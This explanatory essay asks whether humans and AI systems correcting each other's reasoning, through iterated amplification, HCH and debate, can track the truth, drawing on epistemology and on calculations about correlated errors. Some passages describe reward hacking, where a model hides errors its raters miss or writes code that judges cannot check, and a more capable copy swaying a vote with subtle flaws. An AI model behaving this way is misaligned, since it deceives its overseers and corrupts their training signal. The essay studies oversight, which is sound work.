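# Can humans and AI systems correct each other's reasoning well enough to reach the truth?

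## What it means for humans and AI to correct each other's reasoning

A correction loop is a repeated process in which humans and AI systems revise their judgements, or their training, in response to each other's output. Developers already routinely train language models on people's verdicts about which outputs are good. More recently, as the outputs have become longer and more technical, people have begun to use AI systems to help them reach those verdicts. Several plans for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors depend on joining these two practices into a loop, so it matters whether the loop makes the judgements of people and AI systems more accurate or only makes them agree more.

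Suppose an engineer has to judge a 300-page safety report on a dam, written by an AI system. She cannot check it all, so she asks a second AI system to list the errors. It lists twelve, each with a page number. She looks up every one, accepts nine and rejects three because the second system misread the report. Then she gives the report a low mark, which becomes training data for the next AI system, along with thousands of other marks. If all goes well, that system writes better reports and better lists of errors, and she can use it to help judge the next report.

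*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a working loop roughly like this one, in which people criticise a model's caption for a video and the model uses their criticism to produce a final caption. The workflow depends on critiques that are accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique explains how to fix a fault as well as what it is. Completeness is the hard part for the engineer, because she can confirm the errors on her list but can't tell whether it is missing any.

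The best-known proposals of this kind are iterated amplification and debate. Iterated amplification trains an AI to imitate a human working with copies of the current AI, then repeats the step with the new AI. In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge decides who is right.

### Truth-tracking and the kinds of error

A human and an AI who correct each other may reach a true belief by luck. A stricter standard is truth-tracking, which means forming beliefs by a process that would have led to a different belief if the truth had been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridgement of part of his 1981 book, he proposed that a person's true belief tracks the truth when two further conditions hold: she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true but circumstances were slightly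 different. Both conditions cover only situations close to the actual one, so she need not be right in every imaginable situation.

Nozick tested the conditions on cases from other philosophers. In one, a driver correctly believes that an object in a field is a barn, but he doesn't know that the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, and he would have taken any of them for a barn too. In another, a dictator has died, and the newspapers report the death and then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but he would have stopped believing it if he had read them. Neither man's belief tracks the truth. The engineer is in the driver's position if she approves a sound report but would also have approved a well-written but unsound one.

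The account has known problems as a theory of knowledge. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that, oddly, it allows someone to know "p and q" without knowing q, which many critics regard as fatal. These objections concern what the word "knowledge" covers, and the two conditions can still serve as a test of a process.

Whether a process passes depends on the kind of mistakes in it. A random error varies from one attempt to the next, so averaging over repeated attempts removes it. If a reasoner has an 80% chance of being right on each fresh attempt at a yes-or-no question, the majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, and more attempts raise that figure. A systematic error is a mistake that a reasoner makes every time it is asked the same question. If the reasoner is reliably right on 80% of questions and reliably wrong on the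 rest, its majority answer is right on 80% of them however many attempts it makes. A shared error is a mistake that two or more reasoners make on the same question, so none of them catches it in the others. Finding a shared error requires an outside check, a source of correction that does not depend on the reasoners in the process, such as a measurement, a program test or a formal proof checker.

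This is also why it helps to distinguish agreement, consistency and accuracy, since a loop can achieve one without the others. The engineer and her AI assistant agree when they give the same answer. Their answers are consistent when they do not contradict one another, across questions or across repetitions of one question. Their answers are accurate when they are right about the dam. Checking for consistency is a good way to find random errors but nearly useless for finding systematic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses a version of this point by Alvin Goldman, in which randomly unreliable vision would produce masses of conflicting beliefs that people would notice, whereas people with systematically unreliable vision would go on trusting it. Agreement has a similar weakness. *JABER* (2026), a method for quality control of data that humans and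 AI models label together, allows for two explanations of agreement, a correct label and a persistent bias that the labellers share, and updates its estimate of both as new judgements arrive.

### Why such a loop might work

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A computer may be unable to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply proposed factors to check them. The engineer might never have found the wrong total on page 212, but once she has the page number she can add up the column herself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds on this difference. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. It describes the methods as ways to turn hard problems into easier ones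 that people can judge reliably.

The asymmetry does not extend to claims that errors are absent. She can test the small claim that page 212 contains an error, but testing the claim that the other 299 pages contain none is as hard as testing the report itself. This kind of help therefore protects her well against false alarms but poorly against missed errors.

Nor does noticing a mistake amount to correcting one. *EduPanel* (2026) tests a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. Its researchers planted errors among the AI ratings and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, so their checking carried real information. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of instances after a planted error and in 17% after a correct AI rating. Whether the machine was right had little to do with whether the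 experts moved. (Only 17% of the revisions that followed planted errors were misdirected, so the experts were not simply following the machine.)

The other ground for hope is that people and machines may make different mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue this about medicine in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. Burnt-out and tired doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent content, change their answers when someone reorders the same clinical facts, and give inconsistent answers to identical inputs. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other.

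Humans and AI may make the same mistakes, which would make it harder for them to correct each other. Models learn from text that people wrote and may absorb the habits of thought that mislead people. Some cases are also hard for both. In breast screening, for example, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too. Even programs written independently can share failures. In a classic 1986 software engineering experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each and found that the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

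That experiment used human programmers, so one could object that people are no more independent of one another than machines are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts this but argues that the overlap that matters is between the checker's mistakes and the producer's. A human reviewer and a generative model learned from different data, by different processes, toward different objectives. The paper cites altered images that reliably fool image classifiers but influence people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. This is some support, but it comes from image recognition. Humans and models may share more mistakes in written argument, because the models learned from human writing.

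Differences between the human's and the AI's reasoning can also disappear once they start talking. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of doctors working with a model. The model repeated every diagnosis the doctor had listed in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. The AI can also influence the human. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study which found that a detailed AI critique can cover the evidence broadly while influencing which issues the human supervisor attends to. Our engineer, for example, looked closely at twelve places in the report because they were on a list.

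### Approval is not truth

The engineer's mark records her approval, and training pushes the next model toward outputs that earn it. This is harmless as long as she approves only what is true. But she gives a report whose errors she misses the same mark as a report with no errors, so if hiding an error is easier than removing it, training will favour hiding it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score from a judge or test without doing the task better. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading whether the code will run.

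Random slips in her marking do little damage because they cancel out over thousands of marks, but systematic errors don't. If engineers with her training habitually overlook a certain kind of seepage, the next model will learn from their marks that reports omitting it are good. AISI lists sources of such errors in human raters, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. It proposes to remedy them through the design of the whole procedure, which includes weighting verdicts by confidence, pooling raters, letting them discuss, and giving them AI assistants. It also asks whether raters will ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically.

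The problem gets worse if the same marks also train the AI system that draws up her error lists. The system learns to leave seepage out because nobody ever rewarded an entry about it, so it now shares her systematic error. The two disagree less than they used to and she becomes more confident, but without evidence from outside their exchanges, she can't tell this from progress.

### Certifying a source by means of itself

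The natural way to test whether a loop is working is to count how many of its corrections were right. If the judgment of which were right comes from the loop itself, counting them assumes the loop is reliable, which is what the test was meant to establish. Philosophers have studied this problem for sources of belief much older than AI.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. One could collect many perceptual beliefs, check each, and report that, say, 97% were true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, the original observer or a second one has to look, even if only at a photograph. Alston calls this kind of argument epistemically circular, because nobody can take herself to be entitled to the premises without already relying, at least in practice, on sense perception. The argument is not circular in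 the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion "perception is reliable" is not among its premises.

An example from Jonathan Vogel (2000), retold in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), shows how bad this can look. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other information about the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, notes that the reading matches the tank, and records a success. After ten days she has ten successes out of ten and concludes the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. A broken gauge would have given her the same perfect score, so her conclusion fails Nozick's first condition. She lacks an independent check, such as a dipstick, as Briesen observes in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*.

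Barnett adds a more direct version of Roxanne's mistake. On an island of knights who answer truly, knaves who answer falsely and fools who answer at random, Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. A developer who asks a model whether its answers are dependable repeats Raymond's mistake. A developer makes Roxanne's subtler mistake by scoring a model against verdicts that people reached with the model's help.

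One response is to require proof that a source is reliable before trusting it. Stewart Cohen formulated a principle of this kind in 2002, which holds that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. The principle rules out Roxanne's reasoning altogether only if it requires her to know this beforehand. But then she needs a second source to show that the first is reliable, and a third to show that the second is. Because she has a limited number of sources, she ends up reasoning in a circle or knowing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey finds no fully satisfactory way to avoid making knowledge either too easy or impossible.

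The main reply denies that proof has to come first. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to distrust that process, even if nobody has shown that the process is reliable. Alston defends a similar conclusion with a regress argument. If good eyesight could justify a belief only after we had justified the claim that eyesight is reliable, we would then have to justify the claim that eyesight combined with that first claim is reliable, and so on forever. At some point it must be enough that the process is reliable, and Alston asks why that can't be enough from the start. On this view, a loop in which humans and AI correct each other could produce justified beliefs before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

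The reply is sound, but it gives little help to someone choosing between two training schemes. Alston accepted that a circular argument cannot persuade a person who really doubts its conclusion. He later noted that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its record could also show that it was, and he called such an answer "a stone instead of bread". Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that he was right to be uneasy.

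Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong, and the answer affects when the engineer may rely on her assistant. Barnett defends, with qualifications, the view that Roxanne's circular reasoning involves no special fault, because one should not trust a source on any matter, including its own reliability, while that reliability is open to question. On this view, the engineer would need some prior reason to trust her assistant before relying on it about dams. Jonathan Weisberg instead places the error in Roxanne's last step, from ten matches to general reliability, and rejects reasoning that uses a source's output as evidence for the source. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that a blanket ban on such reasoning is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. If Weisberg or Douven and Kelp are right, the engineer may be entitled to use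 the assistant in the meantime, provided she does not treat its own claims as evidence that it is reliable.

Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw premises from that source. Perception is plausibly basic, but a fuel gauge is not, because you can check it with a dipstick. A human-AI loop that writes software or formal proofs resembles the gauge, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. A loop that weighs policies or moral arguments is much closer to perception, because whoever evaluates it has little to go on except more judgement. Someone still has to read the dipstick, so using one does not entirely avoid the circularity Alston describes. But the dipstick's faults are unrelated to the gauge's, so comparing the two will reveal a bad gauge.

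### What agreement between two reasoners is worth

How much one source's agreement supports another depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose two reasoners each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%, compared with 80% for either one alone.

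Now let the errors correlate, with a coefficient r that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (always on the same questions). Correlation adds r × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16r to the chance that both are right and the same amount to the chance that both are wrong. The chance of being right, given agreement, becomes

(0.64 + 0.16r) / (0.68 + 0.32r).

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
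|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 75.2% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

When the correlation between the two reasoners' errors is 0.7, the second reasoner's agreement raises the probability that the answer is correct by only three percentage points. At a correlation of 1, it adds nothing. Yet the two agree in 68% of cases when their errors are uncorrelated, about 90% at 0.7, and 100% at 1. Judging a loop by how often its members agree would therefore give the highest score to the one in which agreement adds no evidence.

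Two reasoners can catch each other's mistakes only where they disagree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the second disagrees with 80% of the first one's mistakes, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, it disagrees with only 24%. A disagreement shows where to use an outside check, but not who is right, since each reasoner is right in half of their disagreements. With more than two possible answers, disagreement can expose somewhat more mistakes, because both reasoners can be wrong and still differ.

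Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a high average correlation, 0.56, among three leading models on one set of comparisons, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Low correlations can matter too when mistakes are rare. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, a clinician errs in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation is only about 0.1.

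Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model. The clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. The audit requires this outside check and a great many cases. In their example, a hospital rejects a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and collects more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. Under this rule, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

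Several kinds of evidence bear on how well humans and AI correct each other in practice. Mathematical theory can show what would follow if people and machines met certain conditions, but not that they meet them. Experiments that split problems into parts, or that use human or AI judges, can compare verdicts with known answers, usually on questions chosen because they have one. Studies of people who use AI can detect changes in their judgement over time. Observations of working teams in mathematics, software and research cover real problems, with less control over the factors that affect the result.

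## The theory of building a stronger reasoner out of weaker ones

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided. It addresses a shortage of training signals, the labels or scores that a model learns from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but neither can reliably evaluate an economic policy or a plan to defend a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the drawbacks of two other ways to address this shortage. Developers could wait for results, but evidence about the long-term health of a transit system might take ten years to arrive. They could instead reward something measurable that usually accompanies success, such as user satisfaction, but they would risk training a model that manipulates its users.

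Their alternative is to build the signal out of small judgements that a person can make. Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, gives a toy example. A question-answering system doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person using it asks it how to quantify solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the system have together answered a question that the system could not answer alone. If developers then train the system to give that answer immediately, it can help with slightly harder questions.

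### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert and X for the model. In outline, the training goes like this:

1. Draw a question Q from a large stock of questions.
2. H writes a subquestion that would help with Q, and the current X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number (decomposition).
3. H works out an answer A to the original question from the answers to the subquestions (combination).
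4. Train X to reply to Q with A directly, without the subquestions (distillation).
5. Return to step 1 with the improved X.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts this in one line, with A[n] for the model after n rounds:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Each new model is a fast imitation of the human helped by the previous model. At first X answers at random and H gets no useful help, so X learns only the questions that H can answer alone. H can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns these next. A person could not sit through all the rounds this takes, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate H's choice of subquestions and her way of combining answers. That model then generates the data that trains X, while H continues to supply some examples. (Their own tests used toy puzzles,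 with a hand-written program in H's place.)

Distillation reduces the computation needed to answer each query. Suppose H always asks five subquestions, and each helper does the same. Two levels down there are 25 questions, and ten levels down there are nearly ten million. Answering them all for every query would be impractical, but a distilled model answers in one go. If everything works, its answer approximates the output of an enormous team of copies of H.

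Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searches many moves ahead and then learns to choose the same moves without searching. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the main difference is that AlphaGo Zero already has a training signal, because the rules of Go determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has to build one from scratch. A flaw in the Go program's search makes it lose games, but nothing in iterated amplification exposes a flaw in how H combines answers, because the only definition of a good answer is whatever H and her helpers produce.

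### A human consulting copies of the same arrangement

If the process ran forever and every imitation were perfect, the model would end up imitating what Christiano calls HCH. This is short for "humans consulting HCH", so the name contains itself. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it has plenty of problems.

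In most versions each Hugh works for a limited time, such as a day, and passes on only his answer. For HCH to answer a hard question well, Hugh must be able to find useful subquestions within that day. These must also get easier further down, until every branch ends in something a Hugh can settle alone. (Debate is a shortcut through the same tree of questions, because the judge follows only the branch on which the debaters disagree.)

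Some subjects may be impossible to learn in a day. In an example from *Capability amplification*, copies of a person who has never studied calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. If no copy can learn the theory in a day, the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano says this sounds like a hard problem and leaves it open.

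The textbook also raises a problem of control, because if no copy understands the theory, none can notice that the book has gone wrong. Similarly, honest clerks can carry out a calculation without any of them knowing its purpose, which may be a bad one. Christiano accepts that combining well-behaved agents doesn't guarantee a well-behaved system. He hopes to combine them in ways that add ability without starting a search for something that none of them would want.

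The definition also has a gap. HCH is a fixed point, meaning that the machine's answers match the answers Hugh gives after consulting it. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that there are probably many fixed points, some of them weird. Suppose Hugh trusts the machine completely and repeats whatever it tells him. Then "the dam is safe" and "the dam is unsafe" are both stable answers, but neither has any basis, because each Hugh is only repeating the next one. *Capability amplification* describes how to avoid this by starting from a system that answers nothing and amplifying it round by round. Every answer then traces back to something a person worked out, and under some mathematical conditions the sequence settles on a single fixed point.

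Even so, every member of the arrangement is Hugh. Splitting a question can remove some of his systematic errors. For example, if he misjudges long sums by eye, he may get them right by working digit by digit. But if he makes a systematic error on a small step, every copy makes it too. At its best, HCH gives the conclusion Hugh would reach with unlimited help from copies of himself, which could still be false.

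### What has to be true

The practical scheme rests on four assumptions, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

- People can split hard questions into easier ones. OpenAI gives the example of defending a network, which a person might divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these could interact. The division need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues require only that H and several copies of X do better than one copy alone, and they think a 10% improvement would be enough to train on. They are encouraged by human organisations, which often outperform individuals in spite of the office politics that copies of a model would not have.
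- The smallest steps are reliable. In the network example, someone has to judge whether a particular line in a log file is suspicious. Sometimes the line alone does not settle it. A login at 3 a.m. may look innocent until another line, which a different helper is reading, shows that the employee left the company last month.
- Errors do not build up. A wrong subanswer can spoil the answer above it. After distillation it also becomes part of the model that answers subquestions in the next round.
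- Distillation preserves good behaviour. Training keeps the final answers and throws away the steps, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the same steps. This has an advantage, because it can be much more efficient to treat a problem as a whole. But it means that an inspector who reads H's careful subquestions learns how the training data arose, and much less about how the model will answer a new question. The training questions must also cover the subquestions that helpers will meet, as well as the questions people care about.

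### A chain of 100 steps

The third assumption is the easiest to quantify. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, as in a proof. If a reasoner has an independent 1% chance of making a random error at each step, it gets all 100 right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it gets most questions of this length wrong.

If three copies attempt each step independently and the majority answer is used, a step fails only if at least two copies are wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole answer is now correct about 97% of the time.

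Voting cannot remove shared errors, which every copy makes. If each step had a 0.5% chance of a shared error, the chance that all 100 steps were correct would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, even if voting removed every random error.

| Attempts at each step | Answers that survive, random errors only | Answers that survive, with shared errors added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 22% |
| 3 | 97% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 61% |
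| No limit | 100% | 61% |

To get back to 97%, shared errors would have to fall to about one step in 3,300. Longer chains widen the gap between random and shared errors. With 1,000 steps and five attempts at each, random errors would still make only about 1% of answers wrong, while shared errors would make more than 99% wrong.

The calculation is too strict because it requires every step to be right. When planners compare two transit systems, a wrong figure for the cost of bus shelters will rarely change the conclusion, and H can discard a subanswer that looks absurd. This tolerance for error helps less with shared errors, because H tends to find the same mistakes plausible.

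### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a more elaborate form of this voting, which he called reliability amplification. It is a counterpart to capability amplification, the step in which a person and several copies of a model, working together, outperform one copy. That step makes a system more capable but less reliable. For example, if an answer combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the answer goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

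In the basic scheme, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random from the most popular. The copies discuss the problem because simple majority voting relies on the copies that are right giving the same answer, which they seldom do when the answer is a plan or an essay. Christiano imagines a problem with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, the failure rate stays at 1% however many copies vote.

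If they can recognise good answers perfectly, the bad outcome occurs only if at least two of the three copies are bad, as in the 100-step example. Christiano argues that alternating the two kinds of amplification can then make a system both more capable and more reliable, provided its initial failure rate is low enough. Suppose each round combines ten decisions and then takes a best-case vote among three copies of the result. Combining the decisions raises a failure rate of 1% to 9.6%, and the vote lowers it to 2.6%, leaving the system less reliable than before. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. The break-even point is about 0.35%. Below that, the failure rate falls with each round until it reaches a floor set by the human's reliability and the imperfections of training.

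Christiano's scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability. If the one bad copy is much more capable than the other two, it can sway the vote towards proposals with flaws too subtle for the others to see.

A more basic limit is that the failures have to be random. If each copy gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes matters worse. Christiano treats inputs of this kind as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. He proposed breaking up an input, such as a misleading argument, so that no copy has to process all of it. He later added that this particular method cannot work on its own.

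### Knowledge that does not break into steps

Experts often know things that they cannot put into words, and a procedure that runs on written subquestions may lose this tacit knowledge. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, uses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case. A friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right, and the solver has to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved all puzzles of this kind. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

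Anyone can check that house 204 of 288 is a solution, because the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. According to the post, step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, as later mathematicians have done for most of them, but it probably could not reproduce the intuition that found them. HCH is supposed to know whatever the AI under its supervision knows, so it might be unable to oversee an AI that proved theorems in Ramanujan's style.

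One commenter replied that HCH might take the AI apart, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way, but doubted that this would be easy, since it could mean untangling obscure algorithms and inventing new theory to explain them. Another commenter suggested a more modest policy, in which HCH distrusts any computation it can't understand within a set limit. That would be safer, but HCH would reject some of the AI's best ideas. Distillation offers another partial answer, because a trained model can develop intuitions that nobody wrote down. But it develops them by imitating answers that the slow procedure reached, so this doesn't help with answers that only intuition could find.

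### Errors that distillation passes on

A distilled model inherits the faults of the system it imitates and adds others because the imitation is imperfect. It then helps produce the training data for the next round. If the dam engineer serves as H and overlooks seepage, every later copy will probably overlook it too.

One remedy is to inspect each model before building on it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines iterated amplification with intermittent oversight, in which the human and copies of the model examine the model whenever the training target changes. A group of copies has more time and attention than a single copy, so it should catch many mistakes. But the inspectors closely resemble the model they inspect, so the engineer and her copies would all approve a model that ignored seepage.

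Another suggestion from the forums is to amplify only once, with a very large team, so that errors don't compound from round to round. The team might consist of AI imitations of the hundred or thousand best researchers in a field. That single step would take a lot of resources, and there would be no earlier rounds to help generate the training data.

Christiano's own answer is to limit the harm that errors do. He expects imperfect imitations to make many mistakes, and wants those mistakes to make a model less competent without giving it harmful aims. That would be enough to keep the model from working against its overseers, but it would not ensure that the model's answers are true, which people also need if they use the model to correct their own beliefs.

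### Whether reasoning can replace evidence

The last objection is that thinking alone cannot give a reasoner facts it has never observed. It came up on LessWrong when Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime contributor, asked why AI companies had not simply amplified their models. His impression was that language models, even after training on nearly all human writing, do not reason well enough for iterated amplification to raise their abilities without limit, and that companies had therefore turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. He asked whether his impression was right. If so, the weakness might be in language models, in human reasoning (so that HCH would never have worked), or in reasoning itself.

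One respondent thought that language models have a fixable deficiency, but that HCH would face a limit of reasoning itself, which doesn't make up for a lack of evidence. Observing something often takes far less effort than working it out, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until no amount of reasoning can recover the missing information. The respondent also saw something like amplification in newer training, since much of the gain comes from letting a model work out an answer slowly and then training it to reach the answer faster.

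Another participant agreed, with a reservation. A model searching a very large space of possible solutions needs some sense of which paths are promising. The many checkable examples in mathematics and programming can teach this up to human level and somewhat beyond, but the participant thought this approach had limits. A sceptical commenter called the question too abstract, suspected that the two methods change a model in much the same way, and asked for a concrete design for iterated amplification. These are brief forum arguments that none of the participants tested.

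Researchers disagree about what training with verifiable rewards adds to a model's reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe this training as the key to the success of reasoning models, and ask whether it takes a model beyond what it could do before. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does encourage correct reasoning, if indirectly. If such training only made a model quicker to find solutions already within its reach, repeated rounds would have little to build on. But a solution can be within a model's reach even if the model almost never finds it. In an example from a forum discussion of the first paper, a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, and an untrained model gets each step right half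 the time. It would succeed about once in a million attempts, so training that made it succeed reliably would be a real practical gain.

Christiano concedes that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believes that people who did so would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. That is plausible for a puzzle like Ramanujan's, whose answer follows from facts that everyone has. It is much less plausible when nobody has made the relevant observation. Even in the salt example, the figure of 360 grams comes from someone having dissolved salt in water. In the 2018 puzzles, the program in H's place could also get correct answers to certain basic questions without relying on X. A person in such an arrangement could order a measurement too, but the new information would then come from the measurement, with reasoning used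 to choose what to measure.

The companies' change of direction is weak evidence about whether iterated amplification works. Even if it does, they had enough reason to prefer checkable tasks, because a program can mark millions of attempts at almost no cost. But automatic marking requires a known answer or a reliable test, so it suits mathematics and code much better than the kind of problem Christiano and colleagues had in mind, such as choosing between two transit systems.

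## Proofs that a fallible human can judge a stronger machine

HCH works through every branch of a question, while debate shows the judge only one, which the two debaters choose. This saves her nearly all the work, provided that branch is a reliable guide to the rest. Since 2018, theorists have proved several results about when it is, using assumptions about what the debaters can work out, how their arguments fit together, and how often the judge is wrong.

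### One path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater said the most useful true things. That debater wins and the other loses.

In their example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. But if both debaters always made their strongest reply, those points would not have changed the result, so the judge can decide from one line of argument without hearing all the others.

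These proofs all depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting. They also describe a case where it clearly does, a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. In a small version, the range is 1 to 64. It contains 18 primes, but Alice says 19. At each turn she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

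| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and rules for Bob. She has checked six small sums and one number. Alice could not avoid being caught, because a false total must have at least one false part. If she had said 18 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no error to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one turn, so a hundred turns would settle a count that no computer could ever finish by going through the numbers one by one.

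The general result is that a judge who can only make quick checks can, by watching perfect debaters, correctly answer any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. More precisely, for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. A polynomial-time judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory limited in the same way but unlimited running time.

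The debate reaches this class one turn at a time. A judge H working alone can answer a question q only if she can compute the answer herself. If one AI may show her a solution x, she can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check. With a reply y from Bob, the answer is "yes" when Alice has a statement that survives every reply, or in symbols

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

More turns add more layers of "there is a statement such that, for every reply". The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

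However, the theorem lets the designer pick a judge to suit the problem, and human judges can't be tailored that way. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's best reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the debaters' abilities, and that nobody knows whether people are above it. Debate also needs facts that the debaters can't fake, so two AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

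### Flaws that neither debater can find

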